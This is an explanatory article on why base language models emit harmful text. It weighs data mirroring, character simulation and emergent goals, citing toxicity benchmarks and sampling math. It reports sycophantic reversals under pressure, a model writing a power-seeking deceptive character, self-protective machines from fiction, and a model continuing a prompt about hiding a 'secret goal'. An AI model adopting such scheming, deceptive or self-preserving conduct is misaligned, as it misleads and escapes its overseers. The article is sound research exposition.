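# Why base language models produce harmful text: mirrored data, simulated characters or goals of their own

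## Base models and the harmful text they produce

A base model is a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Given the opening of a document, it writes a continuation. Some continuations are harmful, such as an insult, a medical myth stated as fact, or a scene in which a machine lies to its operators. Researchers disagree about why base models produce such text. The distribution mirroring account holds that harmful text appears about as often as the training data makes it likely in that context. The persona simulation account holds that the model infers what kind of character is writing and produces what that character would write. The emergent disposition account holds that training gives the network a tendency or goal that doesn't belong to any character and can't be explained by frequencies in the data.

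### From text to a base model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed in the document, then adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that this token becomes a little more probable. The quantity that training drives down is the cross-entropy loss:

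L = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token, given the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens the model rated least likely add the most.

The formula has no term for truth or decency. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a document as a dataset in which each token is a label for the context before it. On this view, a page containing "2+2=5" has one wrong label among many good ones. The team therefore left most of its machine-written training text unchecked, including the answers to its mathematics problems.

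To sample text from a base model, a program draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats. If the model gives a 3% chance to a token that opens an insult, about three runs in a hundred will open that way. Users can shift these odds with a setting called temperature, which divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a constant before rescaling them. At a temperature close to zero, the program picks the most probable token nearly every time, so the insult almost never appears, although the model's weights have not changed. A base model's harmfulness is therefore a rate under particular sampling settings, which cannot be estimated well from one alarming completion.

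Most of the computation goes into this first long stage, pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining is a later stage of base-model training on a smaller, selected data mix, often including instructions or question-and-answer text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and a further stage taught the model to handle longer documents. All three stages use the same training objective on different documents.

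Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. This is still next-token prediction, as *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) explains, except that the loss counts only the answer's tokens. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts.

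A base model can serve as a crude assistant without further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes how an experimenter can write the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's next turn. One early version of the prompt began with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. Experimenters can question a base model in the same way.

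### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point during training. Anyone with the file can load it and sample from it like a finished model, so researchers can use a series of checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared.

Few developers publish a series of checkpoints from training. The Allen Institute released more than 500 with the first *OLMo* (2024), one every 1,000 training steps, and released checkpoints from every stage with Olmo 3. *K2-Horizon* offers 380 across its six models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) released checkpoints for two Swiss models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and its successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), continues the practice. Pythia, an older family of models from the research group EleutherAI, is often used for comparison. Researchers rarely need every checkpoint. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting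 brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, spaced logarithmically from 1 billion tokens to about 4 trillion, and included further tests on two Pythia models.

A single checkpoint can be misleading. Ettinger and colleagues note that the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, strongly affects how good a model looks partway through a training run. To monitor their 32-billion-parameter model, they averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart. *K2-Horizon* reports that early in midtraining, the 3.7-billion-parameter model lost about 28 percentage points on a broad knowledge test and had recovered by the next checkpoint evaluated, with no corresponding spike in the loss. A sudden rise in harmful output at one checkpoint is similarly suspect until neighbouring checkpoints show it too.

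### How much assistant text a base model has seen

A base model has had no post-training, but its pretraining data may still include chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, as relatively free of such text, because outsiders cannot rule out that newer base models such as Llama were trained on other models' outputs. Models with public training data allow a firmer comparison. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), Pythia's corpus dates from before assistant transcripts existed in meaningful quantities, while OLMo 2's contains them.

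Developers of recent models include such text on purpose. Instruction data makes up 6.1% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, and "thinking" traces from other models add roughly 8%. K2-Horizon's pretraining corpus already contains 32.2 million conversations (79.5 billion tokens), many with labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", and the pool they come from includes dialogues about safety. After midtraining, the largest K2-Horizon base model scored 92.1 on a test of following precise instructions, while four leading models from other developers scored between 91.4 and 94.3. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses pretraining datasets that consist entirely of instructions and answers.

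Base models can also reproduce the formatting of their training data. When the Olmo team tried midtraining data that included the special markers that delimit chat turns, the base models emitted those markers in ordinary use. A mathematics score fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answers. The team used plain line breaks instead.

How this affects harmful behaviour is less clear. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 forum post, found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, against 90% for chat models, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. One commenter pointed out that developers had not trained these models on unfiltered web text, and that the data of a related model, Qwen2, included instructions. Another thought the label in the prompt explained the refusals, since a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" has fewer scruples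 than an "assistant". Exposure to a behaviour in training data also doesn't guarantee imitation. *Who Put the I in AI?* found that the behaviour it tested stayed flat in the OLMo 2 base model across four trillion tokens of data that should have instilled it. The extent to which base models are untouched by assistant training varies between the model families whose checkpoints researchers compare.

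### Kinds of harmful output

"Harmful text" covers at least four different things, and an account that explains one of them well may do badly on another.

Toxic language, such as insults, slurs and threats, is common on the web, so the natural first guess is that base models produce it by mirroring their training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered toxic content out of the Apertus pretraining data but still warn that the models may generate toxic outputs. This warning is weak evidence against mirroring, because it is a caution to users rather than a measurement, and filters miss some toxic text.

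Repeated falsehoods are harder to explain. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know any better, or may be using the number for another purpose, such as sending the reader a coded message. A base model's false sentence has the same range of possible explanations. The model may be accurately portraying an ignorant speaker, it may have learned the error from bad data, or (much more speculatively) it may be using the falsehood to pursue some goal of its own.

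Base models can change their verdicts even without pressure, so a test for sycophancy, or yielding to a user against the evidence, needs a control. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, use short moral accounts, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They write the assistant's first verdict themselves ("wrong"), have the user say the action was acceptable, and then ask for a second verdict. In the control condition, the user makes an idle remark instead. In the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a reversal by 0.54 more than the idle remark did. At the end of that model's first pretraining stage, the probability of a reversal after the idle remark alone was 0.46, which a test without the control would have attributed to deference.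 Huang and Cai supply an incorrect first verdict as often as a correct one, so their measure captures yielding to pressure, and some of the reversals are corrections.

In the last kind of harmful text, the prompt describes a situation, often involving an AI system, and the model continues it by writing or selecting a power-seeking or deceptive action. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt says that Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior post. In the model's continuation, David has been quietly pursuing the same post, and he ruins her chances with a lukewarm reference. Cases like this matter most to the emergent disposition account, because seeking power looks like pursuing a goal. But fiction contains many schemers, including computers, and defenders of both rival accounts can cite that.

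### Whether a text completer can do harm

David's reference may not be a harmful output. Office rivals do behave like this in stories, and a good predictor of stories has to be able to write them. A base model that could only produce kind characters would have a higher loss on novels, court records and most comment sections. A villain's threat in a thriller is also an accurate prediction, and the threat belongs to the villain. Similarly, Marks and colleagues find it sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to David and Linda, but fraught to attribute them to the language model that writes both.

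This defence does not cover working instructions for making a pathogen, which are dangerous whichever character recites them. It also weakens once someone connects the model to the world. A developer might label one character "Assistant" and show its lines to customers, so that an invented insult reaches a real person, or might run its lines as computer commands. A workable definition of harmful output is text that would do damage if a reader took it as sincere or a machine acted on it. This definition leaves open whether anything in the network corresponds to an intention. It also suggests comparing the output with its context, since an investigator can learn much more from a threat in the middle of a recipe than from one in a thriller.

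### One prompt, three explanations

Suppose a base model receives the opening "Tom asked the forum why his program kept crashing. The first reply read:" and continues with "Try the manual before you waste everyone's time." Each account can explain this reply in a sentence.

- Distribution mirroring: curt replies follow beginners' questions fairly often in the forum pages of the training data, so they follow this prompt about as often.
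- Persona simulation: the model infers from the wording that an impatient forum regular is writing, and produces what such a person would write.
- Emergent disposition: training has left the network with a pull towards hostility, which would also surface with a different speaker and more often than the data warrants.

A harmful completion can fit all three explanations, so reading it doesn't show which one is right. The answer still matters because it determines what a developer should change. If the model is mirroring its training data, the developer should change the data. *Safety Pretraining* does this by using a classifier to identify unsafe web text, rewriting that text in a safer frame, and adding synthetic examples of refusals that include the moral reasoning behind them. If the model is simulating characters, the developer should attend to which characters it can draw on. Marks and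 colleagues propose adding stories about AI systems that behave admirably to the training data, since the famous fictional ones (HAL 9000, the Terminator) are poor role models.

Neither remedy would reliably work against an emergent disposition, which by definition doesn't come from data frequencies or from any character. The developer would have to change the training process itself, for instance the objective or the order of the stages. The Apertus team changed the objective for a different purpose, using a modified loss to stop their models from reciting training documents word for word.

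In practice, the remedies overlap because stories about admirable machines are also training data, and synthetic refusals also show a character refusing. If harmful output falls after either is added, mirroring and persona simulation can both explain the result. Telling them apart takes an experiment in which they predict different outcomes.

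## The claim that models reproduce the frequencies in their data

Distribution mirroring starts from the loss function. Take one context c, meaning all the text before some point, and write q(x | c) for the share of cases in the training data in which token x comes next. If the model gives that token the probability p(x | c), its average loss in that context is

−Σₓ q(x | c) log p(x | c) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

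The entropy H(q) is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, so no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the data's. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q agree on every token, so the loss in context c is lowest when p(x | c) = q(x | c). The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model at this minimum in every context would produce whole sentences and paragraphs as often as they appear in the data.

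Suppose an insult follows a certain kind of forum post 3% of the time, and a model only has to predict whether an insult comes next. A model that gives the insult a 3% probability has an average loss of 0.135. At 1% the loss is 0.148, and at 10% it is 0.171. A model that gave the insult zero probability would have an infinite loss the first time one appeared. Training to minimize this loss therefore pushes a base model to give harmful text some probability wherever the data contains it.

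The crude version of this claim is that a model whose training text is 2% toxic produces toxic text 2% of the time. The careful version applies the 2% only to the average over the contexts in the data. Suppose 95% of contexts lead to an insult 1% of the time and the other 5%, say quarrels in comment sections, lead to one 21% of the time. The overall rate is 2%, but a tester who takes every prompt from the quarrels will see insults in 21% of outputs, even if the model mirrors its data perfectly. Only the careful version follows from the training loss. It is also much harder to check, because the tester has to know how often harmful text follows the contexts being tested, not just how common it is in the corpus.

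### From word counts to stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces language models to a 1949 proposal by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. For decades engineers built them by counting word sequences. For example, an n-gram model can estimate the chance of a word after four given words by dividing the number of times it followed those four by the number of times the four occurred. Such a model reproduces the frequencies in its data by construction, apart from adjustments for sequences the corpus lacks. These models used short contexts, usually five words or fewer, while a modern network can use many pages.

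Bender and her co-authors call a language model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and with no reference to meaning. This description makes one claim about frequencies and another about understanding, and distribution mirroring requires only the claim about frequencies. A network might match the frequencies of medical writing by representing a good deal of medical knowledge, since the loss doesn't depend on how the network achieves the match.

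Their essay also explains why a model that accurately reproduces its corpus can still misrepresent people. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training pages from links posted on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. In another of their examples, texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often, and a model that learns those frequencies will repeat the association.

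They depart from strict mirroring on one point. Citing an experiment on toxic language from the year before, they expect models to "reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input". A model that amplifies a bias does not exactly match the frequencies in its data.

### Toxic text without a prompt

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested five early language models in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They scored text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. They called text toxic if it scored 0.5 or above. In one test, they gave each model its start marker instead of a prompt and drew 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens.

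Every system produced something toxic fairly soon. Within 100 samples the worst score passed 0.5 on average, and for most systems it passed 0.9 within 1,000. That sounds alarming, but a low rate is enough to produce it. If each sample has probability r of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic sample in n is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 2% of a model's samples are toxic, the chance of at least one toxic passage is about 40% in 25 samples and about 87% in 100. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted samples 33% of the time, which implies that about 1.6% of its samples were toxic.

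Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, were toxic, as were 2.1% of those in OpenWebText, an open replica. Comparing these rates with the rate in GPT-2's output gives no sign of amplification, but the comparison is loose because a whole document is more likely to contain some toxic text than a 20-token output. The classifier is another source of error. Its scores correlated less closely with the researchers' judgments on GPT-2's output (0.65) than on human documents (0.83), and it is prone to rate African American English as toxic.

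Differences between the systems are better evidence, because the same measuring error affects all of them. GPT-1, trained on novels and other books, took fewer samples to produce toxic text than the other models, and 9.1% of the sentences sampled from its book corpus were toxic. GPT-3, whose training data was designed to resemble GPT-2's, behaved much like GPT-2. These are correlations across a handful of models that also differ in size and design, but they are in the direction we would expect if models mirrored their data.

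The last two systems were the same network, CTRL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. Each of its training documents began with a code for the document's source, so a user can request web text or Wikipedia text by supplying the matching code. CTRL was much less toxic with the Wikipedia code than with the web code. The crude version of mirroring can't explain this gap, because the corpus and the weights were identical in both cases. The careful version predicts it, because abuse is rarer after a Wikipedia code than after a web code.

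### What the prompt adds

For the second test, Gehman's team took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut every sentence in half. They used the first half as a prompt, which each system completed 25 times.

| System | Main training text | At least one toxic completion in 25, toxic prompts | The same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 90% | 60% |
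| GPT-2 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web code | Mixed | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | Mixed | 82% | 44% |

For GPT-2, the figures imply an average rate of at least 2.6% per completion after non-toxic prompts and at least 8% after toxic ones. These are minimums because prompts differ, and a few very provocative ones can raise the average rate without adding much to the share of prompts that yield at least one toxic completion. The two versions of CTRL, whose results differ widely without a prompt, give nearly the same results with one, because half a sentence of real text helps a model predict what comes next more than a code for the text's source does.

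On 1,225 prompts, some toxic and some innocuous, all five systems produced at least one completion scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity. The innocuous prompts tended to end with an opening quotation mark or a fragment such as "full of", where a swearword could naturally follow. The careful version of the claim about frequencies explains these cases well.

Later work found the same dependence on context in other models. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor to the dataset, reports a correlation of 0.65 between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation for base models, compared with 0.44 for instruction-tuned models and 0.49 for preference-tuned models. This difference would be expected if pretraining teaches a network to match its context and post-training teaches it something else. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher models, found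 that larger models followed the prompt's toxicity more closely than smaller ones, with the effect levelling off near 7.1 billion parameters. This is also consistent with the claim, because a larger model has a lower loss and should match the data's conditional frequencies more closely, but it is equally consistent with larger models being better at inferring what sort of person is writing.

One result in *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google language model, appears to directly contradict the claim that models mirror their data. The report compared the model's completions with the original human endings of the same sentences. As the prompts became more toxic, the model's completions also became more toxic, while the human endings became slightly less toxic. If the model reproduced human frequencies, its completions should have followed the same trend as the human endings.

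The way Gehman's team picked the sentences accounts for much of the discrepancy. They selected whole sentences by toxicity, then cut each one in two. A highly toxic sentence with a mild first half must have a toxic second half, so the dataset contains far more mild openings with toxic endings than ordinary web text does. *GLaM* gives this explanation for the human line. For the model's line, it cites the known tendency of other language models to repeat phrases from their prompts. If models do this more than human writers, that is a real departure from mirroring. The dataset can't show whether they do, because the comparison requires sentences that weren't selected for toxicity.

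### A more toxic model and its corpus

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta built to match GPT-3. Its training data included a large collection of Reddit conversations. They had it continue 10,000 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times each, and found it more toxic than either GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They suspect that the unmoderated social media text made it more toxic.

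In their report, OPT was also better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech. Its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 0.81 against 0.67 when the models were given a few examples and could answer yes, no or neither. Exposure to abusive text would help a model both write it and recognise it. On one test of stereotypes, OPT rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 69.5% of pairs, and GPT-3 did so in 67.2%. On another, OPT scored slightly lower than GPT-3, 59.9% against 60.8%, so these tests don't show a general increase in prejudice from the Reddit data.

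Zhang's team did not train a second OPT without Reddit, and they accessed GPT-3 through a commercial interface that may have included safety controls. The comparison suggests that a corpus shapes a model's toxicity, but it does not isolate the effect of any one part of the corpus. Researchers can isolate that effect only by altering the corpus and keeping everything else fixed.

### Amplification

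*Scaling Language Models* reports that Gopher's unprompted samples were slightly less toxic than its training data, and that their toxicity did not rise with model size. A model that produced more harmful text than its data contains would be the hardest result for this account to explain.

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, concluded instead that GPT-2 amplifies the toxicity in its training data, WebText. They gave the 774-million-parameter version 5,000 story-writing prompts, such as "You are a god that hunts other gods", and let it write up to 200 tokens for each. Its output had an average toxicity score of about 0.21, compared with 0.133 for 5,000 WebText samples of the same maximum length. They found amplification with every common sampling method.

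Their explanation concerns rare words. Averaged over many contexts, GPT-2's token probabilities correlated with the frequencies in WebText at 0.96, but the model gave slightly too much probability to unlikely tokens, which include many toxic words. Such an error can matter over a long passage. If a slur should have a 0.1% chance at each step and the model gives it 0.2%, the chance of at least one slur in 200 tokens rises from 18% to 33%. The model does fail to mirror its data here, but an ordinary imperfect fit is enough to explain the result, without any hostile tendency.

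But the figures that Xu and colleagues report don't support rare words as the main cause. When the program could choose only among the ten most probable tokens at each step, which removes nearly all the unlikely ones, the average toxicity was 0.216. It was 0.206 with 20 tokens and 0.209 with 40. Most of the excess over 0.133 therefore remains when the least likely tokens are excluded.

### How sampling distorts the frequencies

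Defenders of mirroring can also blame the sampling settings. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σᵧ p(y)^(1/T)

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes the most likely continuation more likely and the least likely one rarer. When there are two possible continuations, one with a 60% chance rises to 69%, because 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, and one with a 10% chance falls to 1.2%, because 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) = 0.012. When there are three, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%.

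Another common method, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. With the total at 90%, as in the tests by Gehman's team and Zhang's, an insult among the discarded tokens can't appear, while a token with a 60% probability rises to as much as 67%. Under these settings, even a model whose learned probabilities matched the data exactly would produce text with different frequencies.

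The effect of sharpening on harm depends on whether the harmful continuation is the most probable one. It usually isn't after an ordinary prompt, so a low temperature should make the output milder. After an abusive prompt it may well be, in which case a low temperature should make the output more harmful. Xu's team found that lowering the temperature reduced toxicity on the story prompts but increased it on the 5,000 most toxic prompts from Gehman's collection. On those toxic prompts, beam search, which looks for the most probable passage as a whole, raised toxicity further as the search widened.

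So sampling explains some amplification, but it cannot explain the excess on the story prompts (0.21 against 0.133), because sharpening the probabilities reduces toxicity there.

A mismatch of contexts is a better candidate explanation. The figure of 0.133 describes web pages in general, many of them news articles, whereas the model was writing fiction, which has fights and villains. By a rough comparison of sentences with documents, the book corpus used to train GPT-1 had about twice WebText's share of toxic text. A fair test would score stories that people had written for the same 5,000 prompts. If those also averaged 0.21, there would be no amplification to explain. Without that comparison, the experiment is evidence against the crude version of the mirroring claim but not against the careful one.

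### Falsehoods that people repeat

If a base model mirrors its data, it should repeat a popular misconception about as often as its sources do, because the loss has no term for truth. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are likely under its training distribution. More training should reduce arithmetic slips, but it could make imitative falsehoods more frequent, because the model learns more of the false things people say.

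TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of superstition or misinformation. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on plain trivia questions of similar form. We would expect this combination if models mirror their data, but not if they simply lack ability. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the authors had discarded many candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly.

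The trend with size did not hold for every later model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of answers both truthful and informative rose from about a third for the 7-billion-parameter base model to about half for the 70-billion-parameter one. This measure differs from the earlier one, on which a model can score as truthful by declining to answer. Still, a simple rule that better predictors repeat more myths looks too strong.

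Someone who holds the careful version can explain this. The relevant frequency is how often a falsehood follows that question in that setting, and a quiz with numbered answers is a different setting from a forum for conspiracy theorists. *TruthfulQA* also reports that GPT-3 was more truthful after a prompt that asked for careful, literal answers than after one that modelled false beliefs. But if a rise and a fall in truthfulness both count as mirroring, the account explains nothing until someone measures the frequencies independently.

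### Prompts without a precedent

Nobody can measure these frequencies for most prompts, because the prompt never occurs in the data, which makes q(x | c) zero divided by zero. The prompts in Gehman's collection average about 12 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 2 × 10⁵⁶ possible strings of that length, while OPT's corpus has about 1.8 × 10¹¹ tokens. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the tokens in the corpus.

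The total loss makes the difficulty exact. It averages over contexts, each weighted by its frequency q(c):

L = Σ_c q(c) · [ H(q(· | c)) + KL(q(· | c) ‖ p(· | c)) ]

A context with q(c) = 0 contributes nothing to the sum. Two networks could have the same loss on every document in the corpus, and so score equally under the formula, even if one responded politely to a new prompt and the other viciously. A network's response to a new prompt depends on how it generalises, which depends on its architecture and the path that training took.

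Base models do generalise. Zhang's team were surprised at how well OPT predicted a set of conversations in which each speaker has an assigned personality, since OPT hadn't been trained on the task. They worried that the conversations had leaked into the training corpus. But they searched the corpus for the first conversation and didn't find it, and OPT did about as well on a test portion that had never been public as on the published one. OPT can't have predicted the unpublished conversations by looking up what followed the same words in its training data.

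One way to defend the account is to redefine q so that it describes the people and circumstances that produced the corpus, rather than the corpus itself. A new prompt then has a frequency for each continuation, which is how often people would have continued it that way, and an experimenter could estimate these frequencies by asking them. This definition is sensible, and it is probably what most people mean when they say that a model reflects its data. The account still needs a reason to think that training on a finite sample brings the network close to these frequencies for prompts that the sample doesn't contain.

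Some prompts fall outside even this definition. Earlier researchers had used a search procedure to find nonsense strings that made GPT-2 produce abuse, many of which contained a racial term or a swearword. In results that Xu and colleagues reproduce, ten of these strings led to toxic text in 318 of 500 samples, or 64%. Prompts that only named an ethnic or religious group did so in 8 to 12% of samples. No one writes the nonsense strings, so there is no human frequency for GPT-2 to match. A defender of the claim can answer that the closest text in the corpus contains the same offensive words and is mostly abusive.

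The answer is plausible, but it depends on a judgment of what makes two contexts close. Consider a prompt in which the computer of a lunar greenhouse learns that its operators mean to switch it off. If closeness means similar vocabulary, the nearest documents are about horticulture and spaceflight, where deception is rare, and mirroring predicts a harmless continuation. If it means similar plot, the nearest documents are science fiction stories in which computers often deceive people, and mirroring predicts a sinister continuation. If closeness depends mainly on who seems to be speaking, the prediction comes from a theory about characters, and the frequencies only supply the probabilities.

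## The claim that models simulate characters

On the persona simulation account, the text so far is evidence about who is writing. It rarely settles the matter, so the model has to average over several candidates. If x is the text so far, y a possible continuation and z a character, then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is how probable the character is, given the text. The second is how likely that character is to write the continuation.

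Suppose a model could be simulating only two characters. A helpful character has a 90% probability at the start and writes a harmful line 1% of the time, while a malicious one has a 10% probability and writes a harmful line 50% of the time. The chance that the first line is harmful is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%. If it is, then by Bayes' rule the probability of the malicious character rises to 0.05 / 0.059, or about 85%, and the chance that the next line is harmful rises to 42.5%.

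| Text so far | Probability of the malicious character | Chance that the next line is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 5.9% |
| One harmful line | 84.7% | 42.5% |
| Two harmful lines | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| One harmless line | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| One harmful line, then six harmless ones | 8.4% | 5.1% |

Only the estimate of who is writing changes. The weights stay the same, and neither character becomes nastier. A harmful line makes the odds that the malicious character is writing 50 times higher, while a harmless line roughly halves them, so it takes six harmless lines to undo one harmful one.

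If two such people had written the training data in these proportions, a model that exactly matched the data's frequencies would give the same figures, so the formula doesn't distinguish persona simulation from mirroring. If persona simulation is right, something inside the network also corresponds to z, and the network uses it to compute probabilities even for prompts unlike anything in the data. An insult in a discussion of chess should then raise the chance of malicious advice about mushrooms, even if no training document contains both, because the same sort of person might write both.

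### Authors in a toy encyclopedia

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations influence what the models write.

His simplest demonstration is an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, and the three types are equally common. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than today's language models use) to predict them, without telling it who wrote each article.

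Of the network's articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only an O-type author. A network that had learned only how common each proposition was would have mixed A and B beliefs in nearly every article, because the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. From the network's internal state at the fifth token, a linear classifier identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, a perfect guesser would score about 97.9%, because an O-type author sometimes takes five propositions in a row from one set. The network had therefore retained nearly all the information in the text about its author. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time.

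He finds the same pattern in an earlier network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its units predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer was pleased, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

Both networks were trained only to predict text, so they are fair evidence about base models, although liking a pair of trousers is very different from seeking power. Andreas's richer illustrations are less useful here. In one, a physicist and a novice predict different results when someone drops a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum, but the text came from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

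### Simulators and role-play

The pseudonymous writer janus gave the idea much of its vocabulary in a 2022 essay, "Simulators". The essay calls a model such as GPT-3 a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both a rock and a person without favoring either. A pure predictor can therefore portray agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to its own limit, so a cunning villain in its output is evidence of the model's ability but not of its aims. janus restricts this argument to models that have learned only to predict, a condition that the emergent disposition account casts doubt on.

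The word "simulator" has a modest and an ambitious reading. On the modest reading, each sampled token moves the text one step forward, as a simulation of the solar system moves the planets forward by a day. On the ambitious reading, the network contains a working model of the writer and runs it. The ambitious reading doesn't follow from the modest one, and some text is evidence against it. Suppose a page of mathematics gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. The author only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right would have to factorise, so imitating what the author did would not be enough to predict the page.

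Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) focus explicitly on the base model in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe it as holding a "superposition" of characters, meaning a distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far, which is p(z | x) in the formula. They prefer this description to the image of an actor, which they find misleading because an actor studies one part in advance, whereas a language model does not commit to any part.

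The game of twenty questions illustrates the claim that models simulate characters. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no to each question, until the player gives up and asks what the object was. If the player regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time. The example involves ChatGPT, but the reasoning relies only on token-by-token sampling, so it applies to base models too.

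Shanahan and his co-authors conclude that users who coax a chatbot into threats or abuse show only that the base model underneath can portray unpleasant characters, and do not expose its real nature. The model can portray them because its training text is full of them. A machine that attacks people to protect itself, for example, is a stock figure of science fiction, so a suitable prompt will make the model play one. In their view, the simulator itself has no agency, beliefs or goals.

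They argue for this conclusion but don't test it, and they take no position on whether the network represents characters internally. Their version therefore fits almost any internal mechanism, including exact mirroring, so studying a model's activations can hardly confirm or refute it.

### The persona selection model

In a 2026 essay, Marks and colleagues apply these ideas, which they don't claim as original, to assistants. Their core claim is that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AI systems. They say post-training then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mainly interact with.

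The essay treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. One asks what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and expects training to make such characters more probable and others less probable. In the strictest version, fine-tuning works just like the update in the table above, except that the result is stored in the weights instead of the prompt. Marks and his co-authors think this version is somewhat too strong, partly because researchers have found some features in post-trained models that the base models lack.

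The essay makes the simpler claim that base models predict probable text and have no agency of their own. A footnote sets aside the view that a base model is already an agent that uses prediction for its own ends. The essay expresses much less certainty about assistants and describes positions ranging from an alien "shoggoth" behind a mask to a neutral "operating system" running a simulation.

One of their examples shows how characters from training text can resurface. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips. Making paperclips is a standard goal for the machine in stories of AI takeover, and they find it very implausible that anything in post-training encouraged it. But because the opening already mentioned a secret goal, the example shows which scheming character the model draws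 on, not how often it would scheme unprompted.

### Traits that change together

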